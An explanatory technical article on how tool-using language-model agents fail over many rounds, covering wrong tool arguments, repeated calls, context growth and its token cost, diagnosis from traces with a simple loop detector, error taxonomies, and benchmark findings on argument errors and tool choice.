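# How tool-using language-model agents fail over many rounds: wrong arguments, repeated calls and overgrown context

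## How an agent calls tools over many rounds

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it gives a final answer. A tool is any program the model can request by name, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. People use these agents to fix software, research questions on the web and look things up in company records. A simple job takes one or two calls. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 30 to 50 or more calls per session for research and coding agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

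Over a long run, an agent may pass a tool the wrong arguments, repeat a call it has already made, or do worse work as old results pile up in the text it has to read. These failures rarely appear in a single exchange with a chatbot.

### The loop

The model only writes text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, it "never runs anything on its own". An ordinary program around the model, the harness, runs the tool calls, stores the history and decides what the model sees next. One round goes like this:

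1. The harness sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model gets before its next step: instructions, tool definitions, the user's question and the history so far.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value (an argument) for each of its parameters.
3. If the model wrote a call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the history and returns to step 1.

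The loop stops when the model answers instead of calling a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the caps on rounds and spending in the company's kit for building agents are both off by default, so someone has to set them.

Step 1 sends everything again because most model providers keep no memory between requests, so the developer has to supply the entire conversation every time, as Ross (2026), in *The Agentic Loop*, explains. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the choice of the next call as

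$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, each $a_i$ is an action (a tool call), each $o_i$ is an observation (the tool result), and $\pi$ is the policy, which in practice is the model. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same history can produce different calls. Apart from changes the agent has made in the outside world, anything that happened in round 3, whether a useful finding or a mistake, can affect round 30 only as text in the history.

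The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between actions and written "thoughts". A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it is added to the context and influences what the model writes next. The paper's question-answering agent had three commands: fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a given string, and submit the answer. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, learned the format from a few handwritten example runs in its prompt.

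The early results were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, the loop with thoughts got 27.4 percent right, compared with 25.7 percent for actions alone and 29.4 percent for reasoning without tools. The loop did better than reasoning without tools at checking factual claims, getting 60.9 percent right compared with 56.3 percent. Models have improved much since then, but the loop's basic structure hasn't changed, and Otani and colleagues still describe it as a common default.

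### What the model can see of a tool

Take an agent that answers questions about a product catalogue. It has two tools, `search(query, top_k)` and `filter(field, operator, value)`, and the harness describes them to the model like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "function",
    "name": "search",
    "description": "Search the product catalogue by free text.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
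      "properties": {
        "query": {"type": "string", "description": "Words to look for"},
        "top_k": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of products to return"}
      },
      "required": ["query", "top_k"]
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "function",
    "name": "filter",
    "description": "Return the products whose field matches a value.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
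      "properties": {
        "field": {"type": "string"},
        "operator": {"type": "string"},
        "value": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["field", "operator", "value"]
    }
  }
]
```

In the format described in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, each tool definition has a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. The definitions are part of the context, so they take up space and cost money in every round, even if the agent never calls the tool.

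The model receives a tool's definition and the results of earlier calls, but never the code behind the tool. The definition of `filter` above declares `field` as a string but doesn't list the catalogue's fields or the operators the tool accepts. If a customer wants a jacket under 500 grams, the model has to guess the field name. "weight" is a reasonable guess, but the schema doesn't show whether the catalogue uses "weight" or "weight_g". Since a call is predicted text like everything else the model writes, the model can invent both the tool's name and its arguments, as Ross warns.

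### What fifty rounds cost

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Suppose the catalogue agent's instructions, tool definitions and customer's question total 3,000 tokens, and each round adds a 200-token call and a 1,800-token result. Round 1 starts with 3,000 tokens of context, and each later round starts with 2,000 more than the one before. Round $k$ therefore starts with $3{,}000 + 2{,}000(k-1)$ tokens, and round 50 starts with 101,000.

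To get the total that the model reads over $n$ rounds, add up those starting points. The 3,000 tokens occur $n$ times. The 2,000 tokens occur $0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1)$ times, which is $n(n-1)/2$. So the total is

$$3{,}000\,n + 2{,}000\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For 50 rounds that makes 150,000 plus 2,450,000, or 2.6 million tokens.

| Round | Context at the start of the round | Total read so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
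| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 120,000 |
| 25 | 51,000 | 675,000 |
| 50 | 101,000 | 2,600,000 |
| 100 | 201,000 | 10,200,000 |

The context grows by the same amount each round, so the total number of tokens the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In a run twice as long, the model reads almost four times as many tokens. Only 101,000 of the 2.6 million tokens are distinct, so the model reads each one about 26 times on average.

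Real agents also take in far more tokens than they produce. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* reports an average of about 100 input tokens for every output token in the company's general-purpose agent. With the numbers above, the catalogue agent reaches that ratio at round 18 and 260 to 1 by round 50.

Limiting the context or consulting the model less often can slow this growth. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if the harness holds the context to a fixed budget of $W$ tokens, the model reads at most $nW$ tokens over $n$ rounds, so the total grows at most linearly. With a budget of 20,000, the model would read at most a million tokens over the fifty rounds. Otani and colleagues had agents plan all their calls in advance and replan only after a failure. Accuracy generally held up, and the agents used two to three times fewer tokens. However, the tasks were well-defined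 questions over databases and Wikipedia, and the researchers expect working step by step to remain better when an agent has to explore before it can plan.

The most common way to reduce the cost of resending earlier text is prompt caching. The provider stores the intermediate computations from processing a prompt. When the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses them and charges a fraction of the normal price for that text. If any of the earlier text changes, the provider has to process everything from that point on again.

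Caching works well for an agent that only appends to its history. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Without caching, the fifty rounds cost $10.40 in input. With caching, the agent writes 101,000 tokens to the cache once and reads the other 2.5 million or so from it, for about $1.00 in all, provided each round starts before the cache expires (by default, after five minutes without use). The calls the model writes add another 20 cents.

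Lumer and colleagues measured savings of 41 to 80 percent across four models. They also found that caching only the fixed instructions at the top saved about as much money as caching everything, and they recommend it because it gave steadier gains in speed. That advice probably doesn't apply to a run like the catalogue one. Their agents had 10,000 tokens of instructions, which accounted for most of the possible savings. In the catalogue run, the fixed part accounts for 150,000 of the 2.6 million tokens, so caching it alone would save less than 6 percent. OpenAI likewise tells developers that reusing the growing history can save more than caching the initial instructions.

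When a harness shortens or rearranges old history, it changes the text that the cache depends on, so the model has to recompute work it could otherwise have reused. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that reuse fell to 1 percent or lower in applications that frequently rebuild their context, such as a deep-research agent. Caching doesn't free any space in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once. At round 50, all 101,000 tokens are still in the context, and the model still has to pick out the ones that matter.

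### Three failures, and how they might connect

For the customer who wants a jacket under 500 grams, the agent calls `filter` with the field "weight", the operator "<" and the value "500". The catalogue stores weights under "weight_g", so the tool returns an empty list. This wrong-argument failure is hard to spot because the list would also be empty if the shop had no light jackets. Otani and colleagues give nearly the same example from databases, where a call uses "employees" but the schema has only "employee_counts".

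Next, the agent sends the same call again and gets the same empty list. In one run that Otani and colleagues show, an agent asks about the film director John Schlesinger and gets an error. It rewords the question twice, gets an error each time, and then resubmits the last wording unchanged.

The third failure takes longer to develop. By round 40 the catalogue agent has 81,000 tokens of context, most of it old product lists. It recommends a jacket from round 3, although its context also contains a result from round 6 showing that the jacket was out of stock.

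Wrong arguments, repeated calls and overgrown context may cause one another. A call with a wrong argument could return nothing and lead the agent to retry. The retries could then fill the context, and a crowded context (or one that the harness has cut down to make room) could lead to more wrong arguments. If so, fixing any one of these problems should help with the others. This is still a hypothesis, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

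The evidence is strongest for the step from an empty result to a retry. In 2022, Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. Uninformative searches accounted for 23 percent of the failures and derailed the model's reasoning, and the model frequently repeated its previous thoughts and actions. Otani and colleagues deliberately made a search tool worse by having it retrieve one document instead of ten. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the share of tasks with at least one repeated call rose from 45.5 to 66.9 percent. But they degraded the tool rather than the arguments, and some of the other models hardly repeated calls when the tool worked normally.

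Retries fill the context quickly when failed calls return something bulky, such as a long error message or a page of irrelevant products. A failed `filter` call that returns an empty list adds only 200 tokens for the call and perhaps 20 for the result, so it takes about nine of them to fill as much context as one successful round. Agents can make many such retries. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that when flawed reasoning sent coding agents into persistent loops, the failed attempts took 3.5 times as many steps on average as successful ones. When the results are short, retries mostly increase the bill, because even a retry at round 50 that returns nothing means reading 101,000 tokens again.

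A longer context may in turn lead to more errors. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, but that alone doesn't show that they write worse arguments. How a shortened context can lead to errors is clearer in principle. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) observes that deleting a failed call restores the context that produced it, so a model that always makes the same choice in the same context will repeat the call. If the harness drops the round in which "weight" returned nothing, the catalogue agent may try "weight" again because its context no longer shows that result.

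The three failures may also occur together because hard questions and weak models produce all of them, without one causing another. Counting failures in finished runs can't separate the two explanations, since both predict that bad runs will be long, repetitive and full of wrong arguments. Fixing one failure and measuring the other two can separate them. If the failures do cause one another, listing the field names in the definition of `filter` should reduce repeated calls as well as wrong arguments, and blocking repeats should make the later calls in a run more accurate. If hard questions and weak models are to blame, each fix will correct its own failure and leave the other two about as common as before.

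## Reading the trace to find what went wrong

The first place to look for why an agent failed is the trace of one bad run. The trace is the full stored record of every round, including anything the harness has since removed from the model's context. In the invented trace below, a customer has asked the catalogue agent for a waterproof jacket that weighs under 500 grams and is in stock. The `search` tool returns descriptions, prices and stock levels. The `filter` tool returns specification sheets, which give weights but no stock levels.

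| Round | Call or answer | Result | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `search("waterproof jacket", "40")` | Error: top_k must be an integer | Wrong type |
| 2 | `search("waterproof jacket", 40)` | 40 products, 12,000 tokens. The Tern is out of stock and the Skua is in stock. | |
| 3 | `filter("weight", "<", "500")` | Empty list | Wrong field name |
| 4 | `filter("weight", "<", "500")` | Empty list | Same call and result as round 3 |
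| 5 | `filter("category", "=", "jackets")` | 30 sheets, 9,000 tokens, with weights under "weight_g" | |
| 6 | `filter("weight_g", "<", "500")` | 6 sheets, including the Tern (430) and the Skua (470) | |
| 7 | `filter("weight_g", "<", "450")` | 1 sheet, the Tern | |
| 8 | Answer: "I recommend the Tern, at 430 grams." | | Ignores the stock level from round 2 |

### What to rule out first

Some logs record only what the model wrote, which is often too little to show what went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected complete traces of 220 failed runs and had language models look for the step that caused the failure. The best method that only read the traces found it in 30 percent of runs. When the researchers removed the inputs to each step and the description of the system, the figure fell to 17 percent.

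The inputs matter most when a harness shortens the history. If the harness had dropped round 2 before round 8, the agent would have had no record that the Tern was out of stock, and the harness would need fixing. A log of only calls and answers would not show whether round 2 had been dropped.

The agent may also have done nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the agent. One way is to repeat the run with one thing changed, such as the harness, and see whether the failure goes away. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system in which a model runs code and tests to decide whether the agent failed or the task was defective. Its best version's agreement with human annotators was 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker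 models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

### Five checks, in order

1. Look at how the run ended. If it hit the limit on rounds, suspect repeated calls. If it filled the context window, look for the largest results. An agent can also stop early, with part of the request still open. The catalogue run ended with a complete answer, so some claim in that answer, or something missing from it, must be wrong.

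2. List the calls that broke a tool's formal rules, such as a missing field or a wrong type. This is interface misuse, and a program can find it by checking each call against the tool's schema. Here it finds only round 1. Round 3 passes, because "weight" is a perfectly good string. That call is semantic misuse: formally valid, but wrong for the task. No schema check will catch it, although a list of all the calls that returned nothing is a good place to look.

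3. Flag the calls that repeat an earlier one. The detector described below flags round 4.

4. Look for results that the agent never used. A program can search the later calls and the answer for names and numbers from each result, but this is crude. It would pass round 2, because the Tern appears both there and in the answer. It's safer to take each requirement in the customer's request and find the result that bears on it. "In stock" leads straight back to round 2, which contradicts the answer.

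5. Find the first consequential error, meaning the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure and that the agent never repaired. The agent corrected round 1 in round 2, and found the right field name by round 6. Round 4 made the model read about 15,700 tokens again but didn't affect the answer. That leaves round 8.

Someone who stopped at the first visible error would have fixed the type of `top_k`, and the customer would still have received the wrong recommendation.

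### The loop detector

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give an exact rule for finding loops. Let $a_t$ be the tool call in round $t$ and $o_t$ its result. A function $\kappa$ puts each call into a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't count. The pair

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

is the signature of the round. Round $t$ is a loop if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier round $i$. In Python, with the arguments already parsed and the results stored as text, the detector takes a few lines:

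```python
import json

def looping_rounds(trace):
    seen, flagged = set(), []
    for number, (name, arguments, result) in enumerate(trace, start=1):
        call = json.dumps(arguments, sort_keys=True)
        signature = (name, call, result)
        if signature in seen:
            flagged.append(number)
        seen.add(signature)
    return flagged
```

Because the keys are sorted, the order of the arguments doesn't matter. The earlier round can be any distance back, so the detector also catches an agent that alternates between two useless calls. A stricter rule in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, would miss that pattern because it requires the same call to return the same result four times in a row.

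The signature should include the result because the world can change between calls. An agent that starts a long job has to check repeatedly whether the job has finished. If the first check returns "40 percent done" and the second returns "60 percent done", the second call was worth making even though its arguments were identical.

The rule flags some reasonable calls. If the job tool keeps replying "running", the rule counts every check after the first as a loop. A coding agent that edits a file, reruns the tests and gets the same error has learned that the edit didn't work, but the rule flags that round too. A builder can exempt polling tools and ignore a repeat if the agent changed something in between.

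The detector also misses repeats that differ slightly. "Waterproof jacket" and "jacket, waterproof" have different signatures, even if the search returns the same forty products. In the run about John Schlesinger that Otani and colleagues show, the detector would miss both reworded questions and could flag only the final, unchanged one. Timestamps or request numbers in the results make even exact repeats look different, so the harness should strip them before comparing. For near-duplicate searches, a builder can compare the products returned instead of the queries. This requires an overlap threshold, which someone has to check against real runs.

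A flagged round isn't necessarily what made the run fail. Chen and colleagues found that across six models that summarized their history, 59.5 percent of the runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of the runs without one. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used a looser definition of repetition, found it in 71 percent of the successful runs of Gemini-3-Flash and 59 percent of the failed ones. Some repetition is probably part of exploring, and longer runs give an agent more chances to loop.

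### Which error mattered

Most mistakes in a failed run did not cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the other errors. Another 7 percent stayed in place without affecting anything, such as a miscount that no later decision relied on. The remaining 31 percent persisted to the end.

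Some errors that persist are only consequences of earlier ones. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) labelled 40 percent of 391 errors as passed on from an earlier error and 33 percent as root errors.

*VERSE* (2026) investigated the same question by inserting single faults into 297 successful traces and replaying them, 3,868 times in all. Only 36 percent of the replays failed. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits were the most damaging groups, making 44 to 50 percent of runs fail, while faults in the context made only 7 percent fail. Because the runs had originally succeeded, the inserted fault is much more likely to be the cause of a failure than an error someone notices in a run that was failing anyway.

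*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual procedure suited to this problem. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from, then worked backward from the end of the run to find the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run, or nearly 43 hours for 115 runs.

Different studies would mark different steps in the same run as the failure. Suppose an agent invents a fact in round 5 and a checking step in round 7 misses it. Chen and colleagues would choose round 7, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest decisive error that was never repaired, so they would choose round 5. The more useful step for a builder to identify is whichever is easier to fix.

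Rerunning an agent from partway through a trace can settle some questions that reading the trace can't. In the catalogue trace, the agent ignored a stock level that was still in its context of about 28,000 tokens. The intervening product sheets may have caused this, or the model might have overlooked the stock level anyway. To find out, a builder could restart the agent at round 8 twenty times with the full history and twenty times without the irrelevant sheets. A single rerun of each isn't enough, since the same history can produce different answers. When Chen and colleagues let their automatic method rerun systems from a suspect step, its accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

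### How well automatic methods find the step

Each trace takes twenty minutes to read, so reading thousands by hand is impractical. A quicker way is to give a trace to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. The table compares this approach with the best method in each study, counting only exact matches with the step that human annotators chose.

| Failed runs | Typical length in steps | Whole trace in one prompt | Best method tested |
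| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service, Barke and colleagues | 36 | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| Customer service, Qi and colleagues | 29 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Coding, Qi and colleagues | 120 | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| Mixed tasks, Zhang and colleagues | 156 | 7.6% | 24.1% |

The studies used different models and definitions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the 54 percent comes from only 29 runs. Still, on long runs every method misidentified the faulty step at least three times out of four. Stronger models helped somewhat. On a 200-run subset, Zhang and colleagues measured 17 percent accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole trace in one prompt, and 30 percent with their own method. Their method first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already in an earlier instruction.

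The large gain in Barke and colleagues' customer-service runs came from checking rules before asking a model for a verdict. Their system derives rules from the tool definitions, the company's policy and the run itself, then logs each violation with its evidence. For instance, when an agent told a customer that there were 11 T-shirt options, the system recounted them from the tool's result. The model then read the violation log alongside the trace. A builder can copy much of this with ordinary code, since the schema check and the loop detector produce the same kind of log.

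The human labels are also uncertain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators who independently read the same run chose the same step only 40 percent of the time, and in 38 percent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A method's answer may therefore be defensible even if it disagrees with the label. Annotators agreed much better on the shorter customer-service runs in the study by Qi and colleagues.

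Very high scores for finding faulty steps deserve suspicion, especially when researchers planted the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step on its own, so it couldn't compare a claim with an earlier result. It found 95 to 100 percent of the faulty steps on two agent systems from a benchmark with planted errors. In one of those systems, planting the error had also removed the agent's reasoning from every later step. Models fine-tuned on those runs scored almost 100 percent, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66 percent of the planted errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the natural ones.

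It isn't clear whether the type of error is easier to identify than the step where it occurred. *VERSE* reports that reading a trace identifies what kind of failure occurred far more reliably than where, but its faults were planted and its categories were known in advance. With natural failures and nine categories, Barke and colleagues got the category right in 40 percent of customer-service runs and the step right in 54 percent.

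An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice for a second attempt at the same task, and success improved by 10.8 percent on average. A method that gets close to the right step can also save a person most of the reading. The predicted step was within five steps of the right one 84 percent of the time in the customer-service runs of Barke and colleagues, and 37 percent of the time in the long runs of Zhang and colleagues.

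### Names for the errors

Counting errors across many runs requires a fixed set of error types. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed seven for tool calls, and later studies refer to them.

| ToolScan's class | Example from the catalogue | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficient calls | Answering without looking up stock | Compare with a reference solution |
| Incorrect argument value | Passing "weight" as the field | Compare with a reference solution |
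| Incorrect argument name | `search(text="jacket", top_k=40)` | Schema |
| Incorrect argument type | Passing "40" as text | Schema |
| Repeated calls | Round 4 | Compare with earlier calls |
| Incorrect function name | Calling `lookup`, which doesn't exist | List of tools |
| Invalid format | A call that the harness can't parse | Parser |

Making too few calls was the most common problem in 2024. GPT models, for example, would answer the first of several questions and stop. Small models often repeated calls despite instructions not to, and the models that repeated most also tended to make too few useful calls. Kokane and colleagues suggest that the repeats led to the missing calls, but weak models may do both without one causing the other.

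MAST, a 2025 taxonomy from UC Berkeley, lists fourteen ways multi-agent systems fail. One is step repetition, where an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. This includes reworded searches, which an exact-match detector misses, but someone has to judge what counts as progress. MAST has no category for malformed tool calls.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped more than sixty error categories from 27 papers, including ToolScan and MAST, into six clusters: tool calls and their parameters, planning, decline over long runs, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement. They take the overlap with existing taxonomies as evidence that their clusters are sound, but some overlap was inevitable because they built the clusters from those taxonomies. Repetition has no separate cluster but appears under tool calls and also under long runs,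 where agents reread files and retry failed calls.

All three schemes count repetition as a failure. ToolScan identifies it from the call alone, so repeatedly checking on a running job would count as an error. It also has a serious gap in that it has no class for an agent that makes a correct call and then misreads the result. In the 115 failed runs studied by Barke and colleagues, the critical failure was a misread tool result in 36 and an invalid call in just one. Agents may have made many more invalid calls, but an error message usually gives them a chance to recover, and a misread result doesn't produce one.

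### Measuring many runs

A builder can find what to fix by reading one trace but needs a set of runs to tell whether the fix worked. Across those runs, the builder should track the share of tasks solved along with the following measures.

The interface misuse rate is the number of calls that break a tool's formal rules, divided by the number of calls made. In the catalogue trace, it's one in seven. ToolScan instead divided by the maximum number of steps allowed, which inflates the scores of agents that stop early. With a limit of twenty steps, an agent that makes four calls and gets two wrong would score 90 percent.

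The loop rate is the share of runs that contain at least one loop. A run with one loop counts the same as a run with thirty, so it's worth recording the number of looping calls too.

Tokens per solved task is the total for all runs, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Cost per solved task is calculated the same way, with cached and uncached tokens priced separately. In Chen and colleagues' tests on loops, a small model used about 24,000 tokens per task whether it kept its full history or summarized it, but it solved 31.7 percent of tasks with the full history and 25.1 percent with summaries. The average per task therefore doesn't show the difference in tokens per solved task, which was about 77,000 with the full history and 95,000 with summaries.

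Success itself depends on how many attempts count. Suppose a builder tests two versions of the catalogue agent on ten questions. Version A has an 80 percent chance of solving any question on any attempt. Version B always solves the same eight questions and never solves the other two. With five independent attempts at each question, the expected results are:

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
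| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 80% | $1 - 0.2^5 = 99.97\%$ | $0.8^5 = 32.8\%$ |
| Version B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Solving a task at least once is enough if something can pick out the successful attempt, as a test suite can for code. An agent gets only one attempt at answering a customer's question about a jacket, so the "all five" column, which measures consistency, matters more.

To estimate these figures from real runs, try each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. For any $k$ up to $n$, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from those runs all succeeded, and the chance that at least one did, are

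$$\text{all } k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{at least one} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a task with four successes in five attempts and $k = 2$, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeeded in six of the pairs, and at least one succeeded in all ten. The estimated chance is therefore 60 percent that both attempts succeed and 100 percent that at least one does. The overall scores are the averages of these two estimates over the tasks.

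The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on customer-service tasks for an online shop. With the model Qwen3-14B, a method that rewrites the agent's input solved 28.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 25.2 percent for a plain ReAct loop. But the rewriting method solved only 6.9 percent of tasks on all five attempts, while ReAct solved 12.1 percent. Both five-attempt figures are far above the 0.2 percent or less expected if every task were equally hard, so each agent must have solved some tasks fairly dependably and many others almost never.

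## Why agents pass wrong arguments to unfamiliar tools

The table below shows several ways a call can pass the schema check and still go wrong. In each example, the customer has asked for a waterproof jacket that weighs under 500 grams.

| Cause | Call | What goes wrong | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed field name | `filter("weight", "<", "500")` | The catalogue uses "weight_g" | Empty list |
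| Wrong value in a correct field | `filter("weight_g", "<", "0.5")` | The agent gives the weight in kilograms | Empty list |
| Invented value | `filter("size", "=", "M")` | The customer never mentioned a size | Only products in size M |
| Confusion between similar tools | `search("jacket under 500 grams", 40)` | `search` matches words and ignores weights | 40 jackets of any weight |
| Misread result | `search("waterproof jacket", 40)` | The agent tells the customer that the shop sells 40 waterproof jackets | 40 of the 90 that the shop sells |

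A wrong field name or unit produces an empty list, which is at least a sign of a problem. The other calls return real products, so nothing in the result looks wrong.

### Where the arguments come from

When a model fills in an argument, it draws on the tool's definition, the conversation so far, and patterns it learnt from other tools during training. If the definition or the conversation contains the right value, the model can copy it. Otherwise it writes a likely value for that kind of tool, such as "weight" as a field name in a product database.

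A model can also follow habit instead of a clear definition. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the specifications of seven sets of tools and wrote test tasks with matching tool calls. Three of its 893 calls used `fetch`, `revert` and `filter-repo`, which are real commands in the version-control program Git but weren't in the specification. In an example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the correct tool for looking up a country's capital had the abbreviated name `cou_info.cap`. The model called `country_info.capital` instead, apparently because that name matched the word "capital" in the user's question.

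*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) explains how training could produce such habits. A model trained on a fixed set of tools can choose a tool by reading the descriptions or by recognising a name that led to success before. Both strategies produce the same calls and earn the same reward until somebody changes the tools, so training on the fixed set does not favour reading the descriptions.

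An unfamiliar tool's definition may leave out something the model needs, as `filter` leaves out the field names, so even a careful person would have to guess. Or the definition may be complete, but the model follows its habits anyway. Better documentation supplies the missing information but may not overcome the habits.

### Wrong values and invented ones

Karumuri and colleagues also counted how often each part of a call went wrong. They used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade 391 records, each covering one turn of a test task. The choice of tools was perfect in 77 percent of the records, but the arguments were perfect in only 42 percent.

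| Problem with the arguments | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong value | 223 |
| Irrelevant argument | 44 |
| Wrong format | 35 |
| Wrong type | 31 |
| Missing argument | 16 |
| Wrong argument name | 11 |

The rows add up to more than the number of imperfect records, so some records must appear in more than one row. Wrong values may lead by even more than the table shows, because the scoring rules also marked down the type, format and relevance of any argument with a wrong value. When a model from another company, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, rescored the records, wrong values again outnumbered the next most common problem by at least four to one.

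However, these records don't come from working agents. No tool ran, and only another model checked whether the values were right. A live tool might have accepted some values that the scoring model marked wrong and rejected others that it passed.

The pattern does fit what a definition usually contains. The model can copy the names and types of the parameters from it, but often has to work out the values itself. (As in ToolScan, guessing "weight" counts as a wrong value, because the parameter's name is `field`.)

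Tools with more parameters scored somewhat lower, though the correlation between parameter count and score was fairly weak, at -0.29 across 222 tools. The Git tools averaged 11.2 parameters each, 95 percent of them optional, and Git had the lowest overall score of the seven sets. One parameter, `ref`, occurs in seven Git tools with different meanings. In `log` it's the point to start from, and in `diff` it's the version to compare against. The number of tools to choose from didn't seem to matter much. A set of 56 browser tools scored 0.935 out of 1, while a set of 14 file tools scored 0.876.

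Sometimes an agent can't find the right value because the user never gave it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test built on unclear user instructions. When a request lacked a required value, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. The suggested reason is that models learn to predict the next piece of text, and a plausible value is a natural continuation of a half-written call.

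An agent sometimes has to invent a value. The definition of `search` requires `top_k`, the number of products to return, and hardly any customer would specify that, so it's fine for the agent to choose 40. Inventing a size is worse, because the agent rules out jackets that might have fitted and doesn't tell the customer.

The harness may also prevent the agent from asking the user for a missing value. If the agent can't look the value up either, it can only guess or give up. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 108 office, teaching and programming tasks across 32 applications, and instructed them not to seek confirmation or further information from the user.

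### Choosing between similar tools

Sensible arguments don't help if the agent sends them to the wrong tool. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that needed several tools from a collection of 1,228 real web services. One request was for a list of hotel amenity codes. The model chose an Airbnb tool that lists amenities, but the correct tool came from Priceline, a hotel-booking site.

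Another request was for airports in France. The model chose a tool that returns every airport in its database and has no country parameter, although another tool accepts a country code. He and colleagues conclude that models sometimes pick a tool by its description and overlook its parameters. The catalogue agent makes the same mistake when it puts "under 500 grams" into `search`, which has no parameter for a weight limit. Kimi-K2 failed this way much less often, so the researchers suggest that training on tool use can reduce such failures.

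They give examples of these failures without counting them, so it's unclear how common each one is. Some of the examples are also debatable. When one user asked for "a quick read on recent air pollution", the tools for current and historical pollution were both reasonable choices, but the benchmark marked only the historical one as right.

He and colleagues tested the effect of less direct requests by writing each request in two versions. For example, "sort hotels by review score" might become "hotels with good record" in the indirect version. Claude 4 picked 86 percent of the required tools with the direct versions and 67 percent with the indirect ones. Its score for filling in parameters fell less, from 84 to 79 percent. Vague wording therefore seems to harm the choice of tool more than the arguments.

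### When the call succeeds and the agent still fails

Li and colleagues found no significant correlation across models between how often tools returned errors and how many of their 108 tasks the model solved. They suggest that error messages can help an agent understand a tool. The message about `top_k`, for example, helped the catalogue agent correct its first call.

For most individual models, though, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. Hard tasks could explain both the errors and the failures.

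Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare models with people in *ComplexMCP*. They built seven simulated applications, including a messaging service and a shop, and set 47 tasks in them. Three volunteers used the same tools and documentation as the models.

| | Malformed calls per task | Other failed calls per task | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.46 | 6.55 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 0.74 | 42% |
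| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.68 | 55% |
| Human volunteers | 0 | 0.51 | 94% |

The small Llama model plainly had trouble with the format of the calls. Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model, had almost as few failed calls as the volunteers but completed far fewer tasks. Most of that difference must therefore come from calls that worked, or from calls that the agent should have made and didn't. Some failed calls were unavoidable because the benchmark makes calls fail at random.

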